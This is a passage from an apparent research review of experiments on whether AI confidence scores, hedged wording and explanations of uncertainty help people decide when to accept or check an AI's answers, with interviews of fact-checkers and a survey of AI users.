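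### Does predicting a model make someone a better overseer?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects simulation tests with the broader goal of understanding when a model is likely to be right. But predicting a model's confidence helps with that goal only if the confidence correlates with accuracy.

Suppose the insurer's system is right about 75% of claims whether it is confident or unsure. A handler who could predict its confidence perfectly would score 100% on a forward simulation test but have no better idea which claims to check. If its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, she could usually read the score on her screen instead of predicting it.

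Being able to predict a system's confidence is more useful to a claims handler when it gives her information that the score doesn't. If she knows that the system usually reports low confidence without a dated photograph of the damage, she can ask for one before she submits the claim. If she expects low confidence on a claim involving the rewritten leak exclusion and the system reports 95%, she has a reason to look more closely. Engineers may benefit even more, because an engineer who notices that a model is uncertain about crossed sevens can collect more of them and retrain it, which a claims handler can't do.

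None of these tests measured whether people made better decisions about accepting or checking a model's output, which Le and colleagues leave to future work. They found that explanations increased trust, but this could be a warning sign because the questions didn't show participants whether the model's predictions were correct. Participants therefore had little basis for judging whether the model deserved the extra trust.

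## Experiments comparing scores with explanations in human decisions

Several experiments have tested whether people make better decisions about an AI's advice when they see a confidence score, an explanation or both. Most of these experiments tested explanations of the AI's answer, and far fewer tested explanations of its confidence.

### Predicting incomes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how common high incomes were among people who shared each fact. They made their own guess, received help from an AI and then chose between their answer and the AI's. They earned five cents for a right final answer and lost two cents for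 a wrong one.

Half of the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score switched to its answer significantly more often than those who didn't. Below 80%, there was little difference. Participants without the score followed the model about equally often at every level of confidence.

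But their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people and the AI found the same cases hard. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Suppose the AI is right on 55% of its least confident answers and a participant is right on 52% of the same cases. Even if she understands the score perfectly, she gains nothing by rejecting the AI's answer. When the AI was confident, most participants had already reached the same answer, so showing them the score could correct few mistakes.

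The score helped less than in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, perhaps because human and AI errors overlapped. Zhang's participants were also at a disadvantage because they could only choose between two answers, whereas a claims handler who sees a low score can ring the tenant.

Zhang and colleagues then tested explanations on nine more people, who saw a bar chart instead of a score. Each bar showed how far one fact, such as being married, pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. The researchers compared this group with nine people from the first experiment who had seen the score and nine who had seen only the prediction. Like those with only the prediction, participants with the chart followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. They were also no more accurate than the prediction-only group.

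The chart contained information about confidence, since the model was unsure when the bars for a high income nearly cancelled out the bars for a low one. But participants had to add up the bars to see this, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that people only checked whether the main reason was sensible. Marital status was often the main reason, and it was equally sensible in confident and unconfident predictions. With only nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it shows how a reasonable verdict explanation can leave people unaware that the model is unsure.

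Later experiments with explanations of answers had similar results. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), one earlier study found that explanations could encourage people to accept an AI's recommendations without producing better results than confidence scores alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and finally an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 48.8%. The explanation contributed nothing to that gain, but it made them more confident, which the prediction had not.

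A 2025 experiment reused the income task with 112 participants and cases chosen to give the AI a better chance of helping. Each participant's cases were split equally between those people found easy and hard, and between those the model was confident and unsure about. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second group also saw its confidence. A third saw both, plus how often the model correctly recognised high and low earners. The fourth saw all of this and charts of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction.

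All three groups that saw a confidence score were significantly more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time, while the group that saw only the prediction was not. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The researchers concluded that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve decisions, but these results compare each group with the model, not with the other groups. The group that saw only the prediction also did significantly better than it had without help, so the score may have contributed less to the improvement than the conclusion suggests.

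Most of the improvement came when participants were unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly after participants saw the model's help. This drop was significant only in the group that saw explanations, and it could be a sign of overreliance.

The explanations had a much clearer effect on understanding. In a final test, 64% of the people who had seen explanations could identify the fact that mattered most to a particular prediction, and nobody in the other groups could. Those who had seen explanations were also better at saying what change would reverse a prediction and at predicting the model's output. But they were no better at recognising when the model was wrong, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Only two questions tested this, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

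Both income experiments explained the model's predictions and not its confidence, so they can't show whether reasons for its doubts would have improved decisions.

### Doctors and blood cells

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* reports a small test of reasons for uncertainty, in which five medical experts each looked at nine images of blood cells. They saw the model's classification and its uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed. Then they saw which parts of the image had contributed most to the uncertainty, and said whether this changed their confidence in the classification.

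With only the score, the experts agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong and unsure. When the model was wrong but confident, the results were mixed. In four responses, experts reported more confidence in the wrong answer, each time because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. A sensible explanation of a model's uncertainty can apparently make the model seem more trustworthy even when its answer is wrong.

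The study had no comparison group, and the experts might have changed their minds after a second look at the image without any explanation. They also reported changes in confidence, not new decisions. Still, a separate example in the paper shows how a reason could prompt an objection that a score alone couldn't. A model wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man had lung cancer, and most of its uncertainty was attributed to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this replied that the entry was insufficient and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked.

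### Fact-checking with reasons for uncertainty

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people recruited online to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of whether claims were true. Each participant saw eight claims, with an AI's verdict and a certainty score for each, and could open two evidence documents. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

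Seventy participants saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, generated with Sun's method. Another 69 saw explanations of its verdict, and the remaining 69 saw only a sentence that restated the verdict and the score.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without ever generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. The table summarises what each group read.

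| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation | The first document's headline contradicts the claim, which raises certainty. Its words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" agree with the claim, which lowers certainty. "Expended to" matches "invested in building", which also lowers it. |
| Verdict explanation | The claim comes from a misleading quotation. The full version says that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. The second document also contradicts the claim. |
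| Score only | The AI has judged the claim to be false, with 31% certainty. |

The uncertainty explanation is poor because neither of its two points gives a good reason to doubt the verdict. The words that supposedly agree with the claim come from a headline that begins "No, a professor didn't say", with that opening cut off. The matched phrases, "expended to" and "invested in building", are just two ways of describing the same thing.

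The evidence contained a better reason. The claim is that a windmill *could* fail to repay its energy, and according to the first document, a badly placed one may do that. A useful message would have been: "Probably false, but this depends on whether the claim is about some windmills or all of them." A fact-checker who read that could go back to the source and find out which was meant, a step that the AI's three reasons don't suggest.

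Warren and colleagues expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance. The table gives the main results for all eight claims.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

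People who saw uncertainty explanations accepted the fewest wrong verdicts, but the differences between groups were not significant. They also accepted the fewest right ones, which looks more like general caution than better judgment. If using a right verdict and researching a wrong one both count as good decisions, the three groups decided well 70%, 68% and 69% of the time.

Participants rated both kinds of explanation as significantly more helpful than the restated score, though neither measurably improved their decisions. The explanations also didn't significantly change participants' confidence in those decisions or their trust in the AI.

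The explanations may still have had an effect. Sun's thesis reprints the published version of the paper, which gives a separate statistical test for overreliance. Working backwards from that test gives a 95% confidence interval for how uncertainty explanations changed the acceptance of wrong verdicts, compared with the score alone. The interval runs from a drop of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 6, and a change of either size would matter a great deal to an insurer.

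### Scores that pointed nowhere

Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that half of the AI's verdicts were right and half were wrong, with two high-certainty and two low-certainty verdicts in each half. This choice is the most important feature of the experiment for comparing scores with reasons. It let the researchers study the effects of certainty and correctness separately, but it also meant that the score could not guide anyone to the right decision.

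The appendix includes every explanation, so readers can compare the scores with the reasons. Each uncertainty explanation contained three reasons, each of which raised or lowered the AI's certainty in its verdict.

| Claim | Was the AI right? | Certainty | Reasons that raised certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for background checks on gun buyers | Yes | 76% | 3 of 3 |
| A satanic hotel in Texas | Yes | 67% | 1 of 3 |
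| Calories in a scone | Yes | 35% | 3 of 3 |
| Energy from a windmill | Yes | 31% | 1 of 3 |
| Woodland in Lagan Valley | No | 78% | 0 of 3 |
| Microplastics in tea bags | No | 73% | 0 of 3 |
| College students' top issue | No | 49% | 1 of 3 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo's armband | No | 29% | 0 of 3 |

The scores have an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance, so they didn't help participants separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants still assumed the scores were informative, and used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The experiment therefore compared reasons with useless scores, not with the moderately good ones that language models usually give.

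The reasons, by contrast, were very informative. Ranking the verdicts by the number of reasons that raised certainty gives an AUC of 0.94. Someone who used the AI's verdict whenever at least one reason raised certainty, and did more research otherwise, would have made the right choice on seven of the eight claims. Eight hand-picked claims are too few to suggest that this rule would work elsewhere, but these results do show that a lack of useful information in the reasons can't explain the lack of a significant benefit.

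Conflict between the reasons and the scores may have been part of the problem. The AI was 73% certain that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, even though each of its three reasons lowered its certainty. All three reasons raised its certainty about the scone, but the score was only 35%. One participant in this group found some of the AI's output "very contradictory and confused". The texts listed evidence for and against the verdict but didn't explain the score, which fits the weak link between Sun's explanations and measured changes in uncertainty.

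The scale was also confusing. The instructions described the score as confidence that the verdict was correct, but Warren and colleagues calculated the AI's uncertainty from the entropy of three labels (true, false and not enough information). The most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least 33%, so 31% and 29% can't be ordinary probabilities that the verdict was right. Anyone who took the windmill score literally would have concluded that the AI's correct verdict was probably wrong.

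### Evidence one click away

Participants in every group also had a good chance of noticing the AI's mistakes without any explanation if they opened the documents and read them carefully. One of the tea-bag documents says that the vast majority of brands use plastic, but not all. A document about Lagan Valley says it is fair to call the area one of the least wooded in Northern Ireland, a claim the AI had judged false.

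All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one evidence document, and participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Participants relied on the evidence even more in a pilot study, in which Warren and colleagues asked them whether each claim was true. Several read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether participants would use the AI's verdict, and added the time limit.

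People without an explanation seem to have compensated by reading more. In the group with only the score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. All three groups made about equally good decisions. Explanations that let people decide just as well with less reading could be valuable to an insurer with 200-page claims files, but the paper doesn't report whether they saved time.

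Reading less could also be dangerous if the explanation leaves out something important. Participants who said they trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, although these correlations were small. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could mislead people by quoting evidence selectively, and that this might be harder to notice in longer or more complex documents.

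They also suggest that explanations which quote the evidence may be safer than fluent summaries, because readers can more easily spot a mismatch. This could be why the verdict explanations didn't significantly increase overreliance, although such explanations had in some earlier studies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports the idea that specific references help, since explanations that referred to particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12% in its question-answering experiment. But Warren's experiment didn't test explanations without quotations, so it can't show whether the quotations made the difference.

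The researchers also improved the AI's explanations by editing them. They made the explanations for each claim similar in length, tidied their structure and added missing references to the evidence or the certainty score. This was sensible for comparing two kinds of message, but an insurer that used Sun's method would get the unedited versions. If even the edited explanations brought no clear benefit, the unedited ones might do worse.

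### A sharper test

A better comparison would use a score that separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as current models' scores do. It would have four groups that see only the score, only the reasons, both, or neither. Everyone in Warren's experiment saw the score, so we can't tell from the results how well the reasons would have worked without it, or whether a strange score made useful reasons less effective.

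It would also help to include a group whose explanations were built around randomly chosen passages, like the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. If random passages helped fact-checkers as much as the passages Sun's method selects, the benefit would come from having something to read or from looking at the claim again, not from knowing why the AI was unsure.

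Reading the evidence should take participants time or money. Researchers could use long files, or charge a small fee each time a participant opens a document. Two short extracts take little effort to read, so an explanation adds little. With a long file, a reason that points to the right page could save a lot of work, while a false one could send the participant to read the wrong pages.

Participants should also be able to act on what they read. In Warren's experiment, choosing "do more research" cost nothing and ended the task, so nobody had to decide what to research. This removed the main advantage that reasons are supposed to have over scores, which is that someone with a true reason knows what to check, while someone with only a score has to guess. A test could offer several checks at different prices, such as ringing the tenant, rereading the policy or ordering a survey of the pipes.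 Some claims would be settled by one of the checks and others by none. Participants would earn more for right decisions and lose money for errors and wasted checks.

Finally, the test needs more people and many more claims. Warren and colleagues aimed for a 90% chance of detecting what statisticians call a medium effect. For the acceptance of wrong verdicts, that means a gap of about 17 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. They observed a gap of 7 points, and detecting a difference that small with the same reliability would take about 1,100 participants. Adding people wouldn't be enough if they all answered the same eight questions, because each combination of certainty and correctness contained only two claims, and one unusually confusing explanation could strongly affect the results. Drawing each person's claims from a pool of several hundred would reduce that risk.

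## Experiments on wording, length and level of detail

Warren and colleagues varied the reasons that fact-checkers saw. Other researchers have kept the AI's answer the same and varied the form of the message, for instance by changing "I'm not sure" to "It's not clear", adding sentences, or replacing one score with a score for every word. These changes affect how often people accept or check the AI's answers, but much less often improve their decisions.

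### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people recruited online in 2023. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the last, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedges were added at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

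Without hedges, people agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), neither of which was statistically significant.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong.

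| Group and type of answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI (reached the same answer without seeing it) | 77.9% | 35.3% |

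Hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. People still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge, while people without AI reached the same wrong answers 35% of the time.

The two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. People in the first-person group were warier even of answers without a hedge, and they were less willing to use the system again. The impersonal hedge seems to have affected only the answer it was attached to. This narrower effect could be more useful to an overseer if hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. But the figures come from several statistical models and have wide margins of error, so the contrast is only suggestive.

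Random hedges made people more accurate, probably in part because people checked other sources when they saw a hedge. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The group with no AI searched for 93% of its answers and was the most accurate, at 74.2%.

Caution also helped because the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted to impersonal hedges as they do in the table, their accuracy would be 89% on answers without a hedge and 80% on answers with one. Adding hedges at random would then lower their accuracy.

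None of the hedges explained why the AI was uncertain, so people guessed at a reason. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the AI had found conflicting information or that the question was hard (51.5%, against 41.3% in the first-person group). Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% in the impersonal group). A claims handler might read "I'm not sure" as a problem with the software and "It's not clear" as a problem with the file, even though the system had reported neither.

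### Longer explanations and matched wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. The models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUC values of 0.75 to 0.78. People who saw only the models' usual explanations did little better than chance, with values of 0.59 to 0.60. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

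In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The shortest was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115.

People's confidence rose and fell with the confidence expressed in the wording. It also rose with length, but the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. If the effect of length also holds for "I am not sure" on its own, adding reasons to a hedge partly cancels the warning.

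Many of the reasons for doubt were also invented, because the prompts told the models how sure to sound regardless of their actual confidence. One question asked what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. Told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

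Steyvers and colleagues then filtered the existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Where the model's confidence was low, they kept only the ratings of people who had happened to see "I am not sure", and they matched wording to medium and high confidence in the same way. In the remaining data, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the usual explanations. But no participant had used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might learn to rely on such wording more than these participants did, since most of the hedges the participants saw had little to do with the model's confidence.

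Matched wording did not improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why their accuracy rose.

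*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to the same expressions, so a model that chooses words by its own reading of them might sound less sure than it intends. Expressing more doubt doesn't always produce a stronger reaction. In a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, a medium level of expressed uncertainty did better than a high or a low level on every measure, whether or not the AI was accurate.

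### One score, a diagram or shaded words

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays would help. They divided 192 people with no medical background, nearly all of them graduates, into four groups of 48 that differed only in how uncertainty was displayed. Everyone answered eight medical questions and saw the same written answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. They could click on the links in each answer or use a search panel beside it.

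| Display | What people saw | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The answer and its reasoning | None |
| Whole answer | A bar with one percentage | The model stated a number |
| Reasoning steps | A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage | The model stated a number for each part, which the researchers then adjusted |
| Words | Red shading, darker for more uncertain words | Token probabilities |

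The uncertainty score for a word is 1 minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.71, so the display would show an uncertainty of 29%.

The step diagram came closest to giving reasons, because it showed which arguments counted against the answer and how uncertain each one was. But it mainly explained the verdict, and it gave no reason why the model was unsure of a particular step.

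| | No display | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI significantly more often. Their acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose by about 6 points, so the gain and the loss cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people, which is plausible because a false statement in predictable medical language might have little shading. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

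The step diagram had no effect on agreement, but it reduced checking. People clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They also reported relying on the AI more often, though they were less confident in their own answers. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain, because a separate analysis of the same group gives a figure of only 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong.

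None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Accuracy was lowest with the whole-answer score, though the difference from no display could easily be chance. By contrast, first-person hedges improved accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which used similar questions. The results may differ because people in the newer study were already cautious. Even without any display, they reported using their own internet search for about half of their answers, compared with 19% in the earlier study's group without hedges. The built-in search panel may also have encouraged this. One person who described careful web searches and high confidence still got half of the questions wrong.

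The answers were identical across displays, but the displays differed in more than their level of detail. Each also had its own graphics and its own way of estimating uncertainty, so shaded words might have had a different effect if the shading had come from the model's stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice as realistic because different levels of detail require different methods in practice. They also reviewed the displays by hand to remove obvious conflicts. They didn't select responses for the quality of their scores, and they warn that such scores are often overconfident. The study compared three displays with the control group on about a dozen outcomes. One or two of those differences would probably pass the usual test for significance by chance, and the increase in agreement from shaded words only just passed it.

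### Text that reassures without informing

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI. Supporting explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, although only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. A contradiction can help an overseer if the system leaves it visible, as in "two documents conflict", rather than smoothing it over.

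Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether explanations help even when the content is wrong. No people took part. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also served as the judges. These verdict explanations, which had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in other tests, described why a statistical model had predicted a certain level of electricity use for a household in a given week.

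In one experiment, the judges estimated the size of the prediction's error. Some saw the explanation for that week, and others saw a placebo, an explanation written for a different week.

| | No explanation | Right explanation | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but confidence rose slightly with either text. The increase was significant with the right explanation and just short of significant with the placebo.

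In a second experiment, the judges saw predictions they should have rejected. Lukassen and colleagues altered the household's past electricity use, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, and ran the prediction model on the false figures. The judges recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations correctly described how the figures had led to the prediction, but they made absurd figures look normal. On unaltered data, the judges correctly called 95% of predictions reliable without explanations and 98% with them. The explanations made the judges more inclined to call a prediction reliable, whether or not it was.

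The result applies most directly to organisations that have one language model review another system's output. People might react more or less strongly to fluent text, and someone who pays electricity bills might notice a suspiciously low figure for January. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, because a fluent explanation could otherwise hide the problem.

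### Replacing a check or directing it

These experiments point to a common risk that people will treat an explanation as a substitute for checking instead of a guide to what to check. Counting checks can't distinguish the two. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrongly classified, and a handler with only scores checks 50 claims more or less at random, finding about 10 of the errors. With explanations, she checks only 30. If reading has just replaced some of her checks, she will find about 6 errors. If the explanations direct her well, she might find 15.

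The step diagram seems to have had a bit of both effects. People who saw it searched the web for 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, so their remaining searches were fairly well directed. Search rates for wrong and right answers didn't differ significantly among people with no display or with shaded words. Yet people with the diagram still accepted 52% of the wrong answers, the same share as people with no display. Twelve people with the diagram said afterwards that they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five who saw a whole-answer score and four who saw shaded words. Some said this was because "the AI tool summarized all key information". People in Warren and colleagues' experiment had also read less when given explanations.

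In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system specifically to guide people's checks. It marks doubtful details in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each (for example, that the model may have confused two places) and suggests how to check it. Eighteen students and researchers used the system on one text. On another, they used plain labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They had to make exactly five checks on each text before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

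With plain labels, people wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error. With U-Lens they wasted 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. One participant explained the problem with labels: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" The improvement can't be attributed to the explanations alone, since U-Lens also ranked the doubts and divided sentences into smaller parts. Still, the limit on checks made this a more realistic test of an overseer's work than most.

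People correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% of those they checked with labels, a difference that was not significant. Nearly every statement they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so they missed the error in about a quarter of those checks. U-Lens had directed them to the right statements, but they still had to find good evidence and interpret it correctly.

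Six of the 18 worried that the marks would fragment their reading or distract them from the rest of the text. One said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". An accurate message about the tenant's email could distract a claims handler in the same way. She might ring the tenant, settle the question of the January damp, and never notice that the system had applied last year's policy.

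## What fact-checkers and the public ask for

Most people in the experiments above were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. Professional fact-checkers weigh evidence every day, and some already use AI tools that report a confidence score. In June and July 2024, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025, *Show Me the Work*) interviewed ten fact-checkers who worked in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas and had 2 to 12 years of experience.

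### Objections to a bare percentage

Many of the scores they described came from tools that detect AI-generated images, video and text. The user uploads a file, and the tool returns a verdict with a figure such as 99.9%. Four of the ten didn't understand how tools calculated these figures or how to interpret them. The director of a Polish organisation asked what the difference was between 65 and 74.

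Another Polish fact-checker said that a bare "70%" would make him more sceptical. He would welcome a tool that showed him "I'm only 70% sure because..." followed by a reason, such as that the data came from a scientist with many retracted papers. This kind of uncertainty explanation would give him something to look up, but he was describing a tool he imagined rather than one he had used.

Not everyone objected to scores. An Indian fact-checker who was half sure that something was AI-generated said a detector's confidence score made him surer. Five of the ten compared several tools or looked for a better copy of the file. Comparing tools is hard when nobody knows whether 65% on one scale means the same as 65% on another. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* describes a 2024 comparison of detectors popular with journalists,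 in which two researchers also found the results hard to interpret.

Eight of the ten interviewees talked about explaining uncertainty, but this was partly because the interviewers asked. The interviewers had added questions about scores after noticing that fact-checkers paid attention to them.

### Evidence, steps and training data

The fact-checkers mostly wanted to see the evidence behind a verdict, including the exact passage or moment. One asked for timestamps and screenshots showing where a video looked manipulated, which she could also show her readers. The fact-checkers preferred primary sources such as court documents and official statistics, whereas automated systems tend to rely on news articles and Wikipedia. When the available records don't answer a question, fact-checkers call an expert, so they would also need a tool that identifies missing information. Sun's method can't do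 this because it explains doubt only through the documents it receives.

They also wanted a tool's steps explained in terms they recognised. An American journalist said it would help to know that a tool had searched a year of someone's tweets and narrowed them down by certain keywords. The makers of one tool she had used linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she couldn't understand.

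Seven of the ten wanted to know what data a tool was trained on. A Nigerian journalist had found that most AI tools couldn't understand his accent. He would have reason to doubt a transcript, even one with a high score, if the tool's training data lacked African voices. This kind of reason applies to a group of cases, so an organisation could explain it to staff once instead of repeating it beside every answer.

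They didn't want explanations for everything. Most had little interest in how tools picked out claims worth checking, a task where mistakes cost little.

Fact-checkers wanted explanations partly for their readers, not only for their own decisions. They publish their reasoning so that readers can repeat it, and some avoid paid tools because readers couldn't use them. An insurer has a similar need when a policyholder asks why it refused a claim. It may owe the policyholder a reason even if the claims handler would have made the same decision from a confidence score alone.

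### Whether the explanation has to be true

The fact-checkers disagreed about faithfulness. Three wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on, even if they didn't reflect how the tool worked. One of them wanted a list of clues, while accepting that the tool might not work that way "inside this black box". The American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

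An unfaithful clue, meaning one that didn't affect the tool's score, can still be useful. If the tool points to a second of video in which the lips don't match the words, anyone can see the mismatch. But people can't use that mismatch to work out why the score was 99.9%, or whether to believe the tool the next time it gives that score.

The fact-checkers' own articles don't faithfully record their thinking either. The Polish director said that research can be chaotic, while the article has to go step by step. He was describing a justification that others can check, and people used to writing justifications may expect the same from a machine.

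### Five meanings of "85%"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied the public in *When Should I Trust This?* through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. All three took place in the United States in 2025, with people who already used AI. Four of the six authors worked at Meta during the study, and Meta's chatbot was one of the nine systems the survey counted as AI use.

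The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medication, first with high confidence and then with low confidence. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. The table applies their interpretations to a score of 85%.

| What "85%" might mean | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong |
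| The share of the answer that is accurate | A ten-sentence answer has one or two wrong sentences |
| The share of the answer that comes from the cited source | The answer is only as good as the source |
| How far sources agree | Some sources disagree |
| The system has already checked | There is no need to check again |

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. The last meaning is the most dangerous for oversight. One woman said that if the chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A 17-year-old treated confidence as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself". A claims handler who thought like the woman might not phone the tenant because she believed the system had already done so.

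Two of the mock-ups explained why an answer had received its rating. In one, tapping the rating opened a panel saying that the rating depended on the quality of the sources. In the other, information about the sources unfolded within the conversation. People generally preferred unfolding text to pop-ups, and they liked seeing the exact words the chatbot had taken from a source. They also expected to be told how a score was calculated. One person suggested putting the doubtful parts of an answer in bold. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a similar idea by shading uncertain words, and people then accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

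The researchers wrote the panel's explanation themselves, so it couldn't misdescribe a real score. A score computed from token probabilities or repeated answers doesn't measure the quality of sources. A chatbot that displayed that panel with such a score would give users a clear and popular but false explanation of the score.

### How people say they check

The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked its answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the sources the AI provided and seeing what other people had said online. Asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were among the least common.

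People checked mainly to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%), and 38.9% checked because the subject was important. Four in five had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the past month. Only 10.1% chose the top rating when asked whether chatbots gave them enough information to judge whether an answer was trustworthy.

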